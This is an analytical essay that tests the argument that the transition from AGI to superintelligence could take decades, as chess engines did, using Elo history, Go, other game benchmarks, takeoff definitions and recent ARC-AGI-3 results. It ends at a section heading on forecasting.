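# From AGI to superintelligence: could the transition take decades, as it did in chess?

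## The claim, and what AGI, superintelligence and takeoff mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all cognitive work about as well as a human professional. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all of that work. Researchers call the transition from AGI to superintelligence the takeoff. Some expect it to last months and others decades. A longer takeoff would give people more time to study human-level systems before much stronger ones arrive.

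One argument for decades starts from chess. Chess programs needed about two decades to climb from the strength of a good club player to beating the world champion, and some people expect AI in general to climb at a similar pace. The argument has three premises:

1. Chess programs took about two decades to get from respectable human strength to superhuman play.
2. General ability is at least as wide a range to cross as chess skill.
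3. Nothing in the general case makes the crossing much faster.

If all three premises hold, takeoff lasts twenty years or more. Its length is the distance from AGI to superintelligence (premise 2) divided by the speed of progress (premise 3). Chess is the only example in which such a transition has been measured.

AI Impacts, a research project that gathers historical evidence on AI progress, made a similar argument in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. The essay's examples include chess, Go and poker, as well as backgammon, which was quicker at about two decades. According to the essay, machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human ability. AI Impacts reasoned that if narrow AI usually crosses this range slowly, general AI should also take some time to rise from the competence of a minimum-wage worker. It conceded that the games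 are so similar that they could all be exceptions.

Each premise rests on different evidence. Match results and engine ratings settle most questions about the length of the chess interval, once its start and end are defined. The evidence on the width of the human range in general ability includes how long AI took to cross that range in other games and skills. An older dispute also bears on it, over whether the gap between a dull person and a genius is large or tiny on any scale relevant to machines. The premise about speed has the most varied evidence: experiments on how much hardware and better programs each contributed to chess engines' progress, growth models, measurements of how much AI already speeds up research inside AI companies, and the physical and economic limits that could slow progress.

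### How to read an Elo rating

Chess is a convenient yardstick because it has a numerical scale of strength. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a lead of 200 points gives the stronger player about 0.76. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten.

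Magnus Carlsen holds the highest rating any human has reached, 2882. The strongest engines are rated around 3643 on a widely used computer list. That 761-point difference gives the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or about 98.8 per cent. Over a hundred games, Carlsen at his peak could expect a little more than one point, which might mean two or three draws and no wins.

That figure is nominal, because a rating describes results within one pool of players, and the top engines almost never play rated games against people. Even among engines, the rating depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one chess variant with rearranged starting positions and at 3829 for another. That 264-point difference is larger than the gap between many grandmasters and the world champion.

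The length of the chess interval also depends heavily on where on the scale it starts. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the human range runs from about 800, a beginner, to 2882, and machines took about 49 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play. At that average pace, about 42 points a year, the interval would be about 21 years if it started at 2000, the level of a strong club player. The difference is larger in Go. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children playing with a heavy handicap to beating everyone alive, but only six months to get from never having won a professional game to being overwhelming world champion.

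### Where the lines for AGI and superintelligence fall

Outside chess there is no agreed scale, and writers define the start and end of the takeoff differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is lower than the average professional. A superintelligence, by its definition, should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matched experts on every cognitive task but did not surpass them would fall between the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by the RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), instead defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work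 at or above human level.

The length of the takeoff depends on how AGI and superintelligence are defined, even when the machines are the same. Suppose, using invented dates, that AI matches the average professional in every field in 2030, matches the best human in every field in 2034, and outperforms whole organisations of experts in 2037. If AGI means matching the average professional and superintelligence means outperforming those organisations, the takeoff lasts seven years. If AGI instead means matching the best human in every field, it lasts three. If AGI means matching the average professional and superintelligence means outperforming the best individual, it lasts about four.

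Real forecasts also shift with the definition, and by more. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to believe that 69 years of technical progress separate the two. Much of the gap probably comes from how people respond to the two descriptions. Framing the question differently moved estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same.

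The chess interval doesn't fit any of these definitions well. It begins at a good club player and ends at the world champion, so nearly all of it lies inside the human range. Takeoff begins at the level of a professional and ends well above the best human, so its counterpart in chess would start nearer to master strength and finish somewhere past a rating of 2882. That stretch may not have taken as long as the one people usually quote.

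General ability also has many dimensions, whereas chess ability has one. AI is already superhuman in some of them. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, part of a famous open problem in mathematics. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since AGI arrives only when the *weakest* important abilities catch up with those of humans. Some of the transition to superintelligence would then be over before takeoff starts. But the last few abilities could also improve slowly and delay superintelligence for years.

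Premise 2 needs a common measure to give "at least as wide" an exact meaning. The closest is the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a conceptual guide. It is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. On this score, intelligence is a continuum with no special mark at the human level. But nobody can compute the score exactly, so we can't use it to measure how many "chess ranges" separate a median human from a research institute.

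### Takeoff by the clock and by the economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The chess argument implies a takeoff of two decades, which is at the short end of slow. Bostrom himself thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and a slow one possible, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter.

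In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed another definition of the same word, which has caused a good deal of later confusion. In Christiano's sense, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This definition tests whether there is warning in economic output, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

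The warning would be dramatic, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has lately grown at around 3 per cent, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for more abrupt cases, in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are sparse.

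A takeoff can be slow by this test and still take only a few years. Suppose world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, driven largely by AI that falls short of AGI. AGI arrives in 2033, superintelligence follows in 2035, and output doubles again within that year. This takeoff meets Christiano's condition for "slow", but the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes two years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition and far shorter than the transition in chess. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to last only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar path in a model built by Tom Davidson, an economist of AI. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People had been calling this kind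 of path slow, but Davidson thinks that name is wrong.

The two definitions can also conflict in the other direction. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could advance gradually for years while it remains too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. If an AI sector starts at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3 per cent, total output rises by only 70 per cent or so in about four and a half years, then doubles within the next twelve months. This takeoff counts as fast because no four-year doubling came first, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

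The chess argument is only about how many years takeoff lasts, since the chess example provides only a number of years. Someone who says takeoff will be slow may therefore agree or disagree with the argument, depending on whose definition they have in mind.

### The intelligence explosion

The opposing view is older than any strong chess program. It goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. Much of the paper is a theory of how assemblies of brain cells might produce thought, but it is famous for an argument that takes up a few lines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people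 can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and argued that it would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

This is a direct objection to premise 3, because chess had no such loop. Playing better chess doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs, and for decades people made all the improvements, at human speed. Improvements to an AI that is good at AI research would speed up further improvements.

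Good's argument has two gaps. It doesn't establish a timescale, because each new design could take longer to find than the one before. It also starts with a machine that already surpasses every human being, which on many definitions is a superintelligence before the explosion begins, so it doesn't cover how long it would take to get from AGI to that point.

Later writers moved the trigger earlier. Bostrom puts it at the "crossover", after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the people around it. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts it earlier still, when AI tools are helping human researchers. With enough of that help, researchers could make three to five years of progress in less than one, which might take AI from just short of AGI to far beyond it in a few months.

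Premise 3 could also fail without any feedback, because the inputs to AI are growing faster than the inputs to chess did. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, then round down. Over a decade, cheaper hardware alone, which chess programmers also had, would multiply effective compute by about 58, while all three together would multiply it by ten billion. But if the ability gained from each tenfold increase shrinks steeply enough, AI's advantage over chess could largely disappear.

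The general case may also be slower than chess because much of science and engineering has to wait for experiments, factories and people, whereas a chess program can play thousands of games overnight and learn at once whether a change helped. *Superintelligence 6* recounts that the writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection to Bostrom's fast takeoff, arguing that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon limit it.

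## How long chess programs took to pass the best humans

The chess record covers almost seventy years. Any estimate of how long programs took to pass the best humans depends on which machines are included and when the count starts and stops.

### The record from 1957 to 2026

Alan Turing published a set of rules for playing a full game of chess in 1951, but had to work out the moves on paper. The first complete program to run on a computer was probably Alex Bernstein's, at IBM in 1957. AI Impacts rates it at about 800, the level of a beginner, based on a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) rates the program Mac Hack at around 1500 by the mid-1960s, about average for a club player. In 1967 Mac Hack won a game against Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who had said that a ten-year-old could beat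 the machine.

The strongest program of the 1970s was called Chess. Students at Northwestern University began it in 1968 and ran it on supercomputers. In 1976, version 4.5 won a section for ordinary club players at a Californian tournament, and by 1978 version 4.7 was playing at expert level, a US rating of 2000 to 2199.

Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, was the first computer to play chess at master level. It earned a master's rating in 1982, according to *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson* (1982), the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for a photograph. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives Belle's United States Chess Federation rating as 2250 at the time of the 1983 world computer championship.

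By the end of the 1980s Deep Thought had reached grandmaster strength, a rating of roughly 2500, but Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat it 2–0 in 1989. IBM scaled the design up into Deep Blue, which in 1996 became the first computer to win a game against a reigning champion under standard tournament conditions. Kasparov won that match 4–2, and Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

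IBM then retired Deep Blue, and the later record mostly covers programs running on ordinary desktop computers. In 1997 these were much weaker than Deep Blue, with ratings of perhaps 2400 to 2500. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz, with two wins each. Kasparov drew two more matches against programs in 2003. Machines then won decisively in 2005 and 2006. Kramnik lost the 2006 match, the last major contest between a human and a computer on equal terms.

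Also in 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902 on the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tests engines by playing them against each other. The highest human rating by then was Kasparov's 2851, set in 1999.

Engines have kept improving since. Sandin and Haworth (2020) list Stockfish 11 at 3558 in the SSDF ratings for July 2020. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), another group of testers, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. Chessdom's *New record* puts Stockfish at 3707 on the rating list of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an engine competition. These ratings come from three different lists, so the gap between 3558 and 3792 doesn't measure six years of progress.

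### Where a figure of 21 years can come from

The "two decades" of the chess argument can be stated more precisely as 21 years. Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind that number. It is best treated as the result of choosing particular endpoints, and at least two pairs of endpoints produce it.

One timeline follows the best machine in the world at each date, from Chess 4.5 in 1976 to Deep Blue in 1997. The other follows machines that people could buy. The SSDF list begins in 1984 with a home chess computer, the Novag Super Constellation, rated 1631. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* plots the leader of that list year by year and shows programs on ordinary PCs passing the human level in 2005, with Shredder 9.

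The two agree by coincidence, because they cover different gains in rating. Chess 4.5 was already close to expert strength in 1976, so the best machines gained about 900 points in their 21 years. The home computers started lower and gained about 1,200. They were about 600 points behind Belle in the early 1980s and caught up with the best humans eight years after Deep Blue did, but they improved faster in between.

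Other endpoints give very different numbers. AI Impacts' figure of 49 years runs from Bernstein's program to Rybka. Its earlier essay on how slowly AI passes through the human level counted about four decades from beginner to passing Kasparov, and Slate Star Codex retold the same research as "fifty years or so". *Just how good are modern chess computers* starts much later, with the chess engines of 1989, to which it compares today's AI. Several grandmasters had lost games to engines by then. The essay counts eight years from 1989 to Deep Blue's victory, and another ten until computers were completely dominant.

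| Start | End | Years | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, 1957 (about 800) | Rybka, 2006 (2902) | 49 | about 2,100 | 43 |
| Chess 4.5, 1976 (about 2000) | Deep Blue, 1997 (about 2900) | 21 | about 900 | 43 |
| Belle, 1983 (2250) | Deep Blue, 1997 (about 2900) | 14 | about 650 | 46 |
| Super Constellation, 1984 (1631) | Shredder 9, 2005 (about 2850) | 21 | about 1,200 | 58 |
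| Rybka, 2006 (2902) | Stockfish 11, 2020 (3558) | 14 | 656 | 47 |

The ratings marked "about" are estimates, and some rows mix rating scales. Deep Blue's rating of 2900 is especially uncertain. It comes from *A closer look at chess scalings*, which describes the choice of that number as a bit arbitrary.

### Points per year

The intervals are easier to compare with a simple formula:

crossing time = width of the range ÷ yearly gain

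From 1957 to 2006, chess programs' ratings rose from 800 to 2902, or about 43 points a year. At that rate, they would gain about 900 points in 21 years, enough to go from a rating of 1950, just short of expert, to Kasparov's 2851.

At the same pace, a program that started at 1500, the rating of an average club player, would need about 31 years to reach 2851. Starting at 2200, which AI Impacts gives as professional level, it would need 15 years. Starting at 2500, the usual threshold for a grandmaster, it would need about eight, which fits the eight years between the grandmasters' losses of the late 1980s and Deep Blue's victory.

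The formula only works if the yearly gain is fairly steady, and in chess it was. Prost calls the slope of progress strikingly linear, based on engine ratings for 1963 to 2011 that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser compiled. Prost's explanation is that computers became exponentially faster, but the number of positions a program has to examine also grows exponentially with each further move it looks ahead, so search depth increased steadily. In experiments with Belle, each extra half-move of depth added about 200 rating points.

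AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps between 1984 and 2018 in the ratings published by the SSDF, a group of Swedish hobbyists who test chess programs. It found none as large as ten years of normal progress. The biggest, in 2008, was worth about four years. Part of it came from faster hardware, since the SSDF moved some programs to a much faster computer that year, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. The yearly gain on this list therefore depends slightly on when the SSDF upgrades its computers.

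The starting value of 800 is a bigger worry. Moravec's diagram gives no source for it, and AI Impacts admits that none of its evidence for the early years is very reliable. AI Impacts also mentions a chart in a 2002 magazine article by L. Stephen Coles that rates a machine above 1000 in about 1950. That is hard to believe, since no computer seems to have run a complete chess program until 1957. But using that rating would lower the average gain up to Rybka from 43 points a year to 34. Starting from Mac Hack's 1500 in the mid-1960s also gives about 34.

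This makes little difference to what the 21 years cover. At 34 points a year, a program gains about 710 points in that time, so it would start at around 2140 instead of 1950. That is still roughly expert level. The 49-year figure is less certain, because Bernstein's program might have played at 600 or at 1000, and any count that starts from "beginner" depends on a decade in which hardly anyone measured programs' strength.

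### From the best human to far beyond

The 21 years lie inside the human range on either choice of endpoints, so they don't measure how long it takes to get from the best human to something vastly better. The years after 2006 are better evidence on that. Between Rybka and Stockfish 11, the top rating on the SSDF list rose by 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. (AI Impacts' summary gives about 11 years, but the dates in its text make it 14.) Progress continued at almost the same pace after engines passed the best humans, as we would expect, since chess had no feedback loop.

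How long chess engines took to go from passing the best human to being vastly superhuman depends on the threshold for "vastly superhuman", which the Elo scale doesn't define. Suppose we set it 400 Elo points above Carlsen's rating of 2882, a lead big enough for an engine to score about ten times as much as Carlsen in games between them. An engine rated 2902 in 2006 and gaining 47 Elo points a year would reach that threshold of 3282 in about 2014, eight years after passing the best human.

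Handicap games show the gap more concretely. In November 2020 the engine Komodo started two pawns down and beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*.

A stricter standard of 800 points takes longer to meet. At the same pace, engines would have reached 3682 on the SSDF list in about 2023, but they didn't. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) has the neural-network engine Lc0 in first place at 3586, just ahead of Stockfish 16 at 3582. Stockfish 11, the leader in 2020, is at 3529 on the same list. The gain from Stockfish 11 to Lc0 is 57 points in about three and a half years, or 16 a year, a third of the earlier pace.

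Some of this slowdown comes from the way the SSDF runs its tests. It ran Stockfish on the same model of processor in 2023 as in 2020, so the newer versions got no help from faster hardware. The leading engines had also become closely matched. Stockfish 16 tied 20–20 with both Lc0 and a version of Dragon, another strong engine. These engines may be getting close to perfect play, at least from ordinary starting positions, although AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no particular upper bound on chess performance.

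The part of chess progress that most resembles a takeoff runs from professional level to well beyond the best human. We measure it with desktop programs because Deep Blue's retirement breaks the other series. Starting from 1631 in 1984 and gaining 58 points a year, these programs would have reached professional level, 2200, in about 1994. They passed Kasparov's record rating in 2006 and would have been 400 points above Carlsen's by about 2014. The transition took twelve years if it ends just above the best human and about twenty if it ends 400 points higher. If it ends 800 points higher, it took more than thirty years or isn't over yet, depending on the rating list.

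Moving the endpoints to match the definition of takeoff still gives two decades, but that figure becomes much more sensitive to where the transition is said to end, which is what people disagree about for general AI. On some definitions a superintelligence must outperform whole organisations of experts, and chess has no good equivalent of that. The nearest may be a 1999 internet game in which Kasparov played more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move with advice from a panel of experts. Prost judged the game to be of very high quality, but Kasparov won. A crowd may be no stronger at chess than its best member, whereas a research institute can do many things that no single researcher can.

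### Why the date of the crossing is uncertain

Most people say machines passed humans at chess in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. AI Impacts uses that date in *Historic trends in chess AI*, but its page on the human range uses 2006, explaining that winning the match didn't show that Deep Blue would have had a higher rating than Kasparov.

Six games are very few. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. The match was level before the last game, so if Kasparov had won it, the same calculation would have put Deep Blue 58 points behind. Deep Blue's 4–2 defeat the year before corresponded to a deficit of about 120 points. The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 also suggest that machines were then about equal to the best humans, at least on the hardware those programs used. Machines seem to have passed humans at some point between 1997 and 2006. That nine-year window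 is wide compared with an interval of 21 years.

Even after hundreds of games, a program's rating has a noticeable margin of error. Stockfish 11's rating of 3558 in July 2020 was based on 330 games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3516 to 3606. After 120 more games, its rating had fallen to 3529 by December 2023. When Lc0 became the first program above 3600 on the list, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reported a rating of 3610 after 297 games and warned that more games would be needed. By the end of the year, Lc0's rating had fallen by 24 points. Changes of this size equal about half a year of progress at the old pace, so they hardly affect an estimate measured in decades.

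The mismatch between human and engine rating scales could matter more. If the SSDF's ratings for 2006 were 100 points too high or too low compared with human ratings, the date when desktop programs passed humans would move by about two years. Belle's 2250 has a similar problem because it is an American national rating, and those tend to be somewhat higher than international ones.

The highest human rating has also risen. Top players now study with engines, and AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record rating is probably higher than it would have been without them. But it is only 31 points above Kasparov's, and engines were gaining that much in less than a year.

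### Slow games and human–engine teams

The date also depends on how much time each side gets, because computers caught up first in fast games. In 1992 Kasparov played eleven five-minute games against Fritz 2, winning six, losing four and drawing one. That result puts the program about 65 rating points below the world champion at this speed, though eleven games are again a small sample. Desktop programs took about thirteen more years to match the best humans at normal tournament speed.

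Humans stayed ahead of programs longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Early engines examined nearly every possible line to roughly the same depth. Because the number of positions multiplies with each further move, a great deal of extra time let them search only a little deeper. A strong human could use that time to ignore most moves and follow the few important lines much further than the machine could.

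This advantage probably lasted beyond 1997, but it is hard to say when it ended because correspondence players were soon using engines themselves. In 2005 the chess machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the ten best players in the world, by 5½–½ at tournament pace. In the same year it lost both games of a correspondence match to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster. Nickel was consulting other engines, so the match shows what a person and a machine could do together rather than how an unaided human would have fared.

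Kasparov had introduced this kind of partnership to top-level play in 1998, under the name "advanced chess", in a match against Veselin Topalov in León. Each player had a computer at the board, and the match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before, so the engines seem to have offset much of his advantage.

"Freestyle" tournaments, which allow any combination of people and programs, followed in August 2004. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won a large freestyle event in 2005, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Hydra competed without human help and did worse than the best teams. Eight years after Deep Blue's victory, a person skilled at using several engines could still play better than the strongest machine alone.

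There is no agreed date when human partners stopped adding anything to an engine's play. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so the results can't show whether the humans still contribute. If the transition that began in 1976 ended only when human help became worthless, it lasted at least 29 years, until 2005, and probably continued well into the 2010s.

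*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that an engine rated around 3700 still doesn't understand chess better than all humans in all situations. People can construct positions that the best engines misjudge, but steering a real game into one is very hard.

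## How long other games and skills took

Chess may have been unusually slow. For other tasks, AI Impacts has similarly estimated how long AI took to go from a modest human level to matching the best people, or at least very good ones.

| Task | Start | End | Years | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 | Early strength is informed guesswork |
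| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 | Accounts of the early programs conflict |
| Backgammon | No date | No date | About 20 | One line in an essay |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 | Start date comes from private conversations |
| ImageNet (sorting photographs) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 | Five people set the lower level, one the upper |
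| Diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) | Just below a specialist, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 10 or 20 | Stated length and dates disagree |

Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to the level of the best human. The other games took between two and four decades, so chess looks slow but not exceptional. ImageNet was the outlier because progress there was much faster. In 2015 AI Impacts remarked that the clearest cases of AI quickly crossing the range of human ability were in easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games.

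### How good the dates are

Most of these intervals could be off by several years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mainly on Wikipedia, and notes several discrepancies there. It infers that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after a demonstration to shareholders. It ends the interval in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. The draws suggest that the two were about equal, but Tinsley was far stronger than any other player, so Chinook had probably passed everyone else earlier.

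Both the start and end dates behind the StarCraft figure are questionable. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the count at the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft bots thought a bot that could beat a recent learner had been possible from the start. The count ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings, well short of the best human. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, a sequel released in 2010, so the 21 years cover two different games. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right.

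AI probably crossed the human range on ImageNet in three years more because the range is narrow than because AI improved quickly. The task is to name what is in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on five people, whose median error rate was 19 per cent, and its trained level on one annotator, who had practised on a few hundred images and got 5.1 per cent wrong. AI's error rate fell from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to 4.5 per cent in 2015. Nobody spends a career sorting these photographs, so the distance from untrained to trained is short. In chess, programs gained about 130 Elo points in three years, which is less than a newcomer can gain in a year of serious practice.

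AI can take a long time to cross even a narrow range of human performance. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye, which doctors diagnose from images. Johnson reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that the average specialist catches 82 per cent of cases and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy patients. An algorithm from 1996 caught 88 per cent and cleared 84 per cent, so it missed fewer cases than the specialists but raised about three times as many false alarms. It took until late 2016 for a Google system to match eight specialists on both measures. Johnson calls this "around ten years", but the dates on the same page are twenty years apart. A 2007 system did worse on both measures than the one from 1996, presumably because the studies used different patients and images.

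### Go: three slow decades, then a jump

Go was harder than chess for computers. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. A chess program can also get a rough idea of who is ahead by counting pieces, but Go has no comparably quick method. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. By 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). That date comes from informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs rarely played in tournaments and had no ratings.

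Progress over the next decade was slow. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, beat an 11-year-old, but only with a head start of eleven stones. (Each handicap stone is roughly a free move at the start of the game.)

In 2006 Go programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids having to judge a position directly. The program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win. It then spends more of its remaining games on the moves that win most often, and repeats the process for the replies to those moves. Programs improved steadily with this method. In 2008 one beat a professional with a nine-stone head start, and by 2013 four stones were enough. Programs were then as strong as very good amateurs, and four stones was still about the limit in early 2015.

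DeepMind's AlphaGo closed the remaining gap within a year. It kept the tree search but added neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. The networks were trained on human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, still expected to beat it, but lost 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October a new version had won 89 out of 100 games against the version that played Ke Jie.

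That last score corresponds to a gain of about 363 rating points in five months. Chess engines took about eight years to gain as much. Games between two versions of the same program can exaggerate how much stronger the new one is against other opponents, but even half of that gain would equal about four years of progress in chess engines.

Go can support the case for either a slow or a fast transition, depending on the starting point. Programs took over thirty years to get from beginner to best human, much as in chess. But takeoff starts at professional level, and from there Go programs took five months to beat one of the best players and about nineteen months to beat the top-ranked one. Desktop chess programs took about twelve years to get from professional level to just above the best human. Grace, writing in 2020, counts at least three more years of progress in Go after 2017.

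Progress in Go sped up both because of a new method and because a company with a lot of money and computing power took over a problem that small teams had been working on. If someone had invested as much ten years earlier, programs might have reached professional level sooner and then taken longer to get from there to the top.

### General-purpose models on a common scale

Each crossing so far needed a program built for one task. In 2015 AI Impacts argued that combining many skills, each improving gradually and at different times, probably wouldn't make general performance change any faster. It also saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than narrow AI. We can now check these arguments with language models, because a single model can attempt thousands of different tasks.

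General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* puts models and people on one scale. It extends a statistical method that ranks models by their scores on tests of differing difficulty, and treats each group of humans as another model. On technical and scientific tests, AI passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own field in 2025. The lab forecast that AI would reach the level of top human performers in October 2027, about five years after it passed the average human.

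The data behind this forecast are thin. Most of the human groups have only two to four scores. The "top performer" level uses just two, one from a leading player on a geography test and one from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a set of competition problems. Models had beaten the medallist's 90 per cent by 2025, so the forecast probably depends heavily on the geography score. The lab also left out eight of its 38 tests, because tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI disrupted the scale. With those tests included, the average human ranked above the experts.

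The same unevenness makes AGI hard to date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed expert scores on a growing set of well-defined tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. It also listed areas where people kept a decisive advantage, including reliability on long tasks, learning from few examples and solving genuinely new problems. The claim about new problems has become harder to defend since the paper was written in July 2026.

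### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from few examples, using simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. At that time, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

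The best scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8 per cent on July 9, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent on July 24 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 99.95 per cent on September 2. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent.

The two highest scores come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which keeps a model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The rise from March to November's 100 per cent therefore reflects both better models and a better setup. On the standard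 setup alone, AI scores rose from almost nothing to about 70 per cent in eight months, which is still very fast.

The human level on this test is modest. ARC Prize recruited its players from the general public without selecting them for ability, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that there were 458. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the median number of moves among the players who finished it. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It clearly beat a typical successful player, but we can't tell from this how it compares with the best one.

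The scores couldn't show a larger lead. The Decoder explains that the score for each level is capped at 1.0, so a model gains nothing by being more efficient than the baseline. A critic on an online forum, momom2, objected that this makes the test close to a yes-or-no measure of whether AI matches people. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

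The kind of task may also help explain the steep rise. Models tended either to fail or to work out the rules and then play about as efficiently as humans. ARC Prize had expected them to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to win. On a test like this, a small improvement in ability can produce a very large jump in the score.

### Forecasting: from far behind to level

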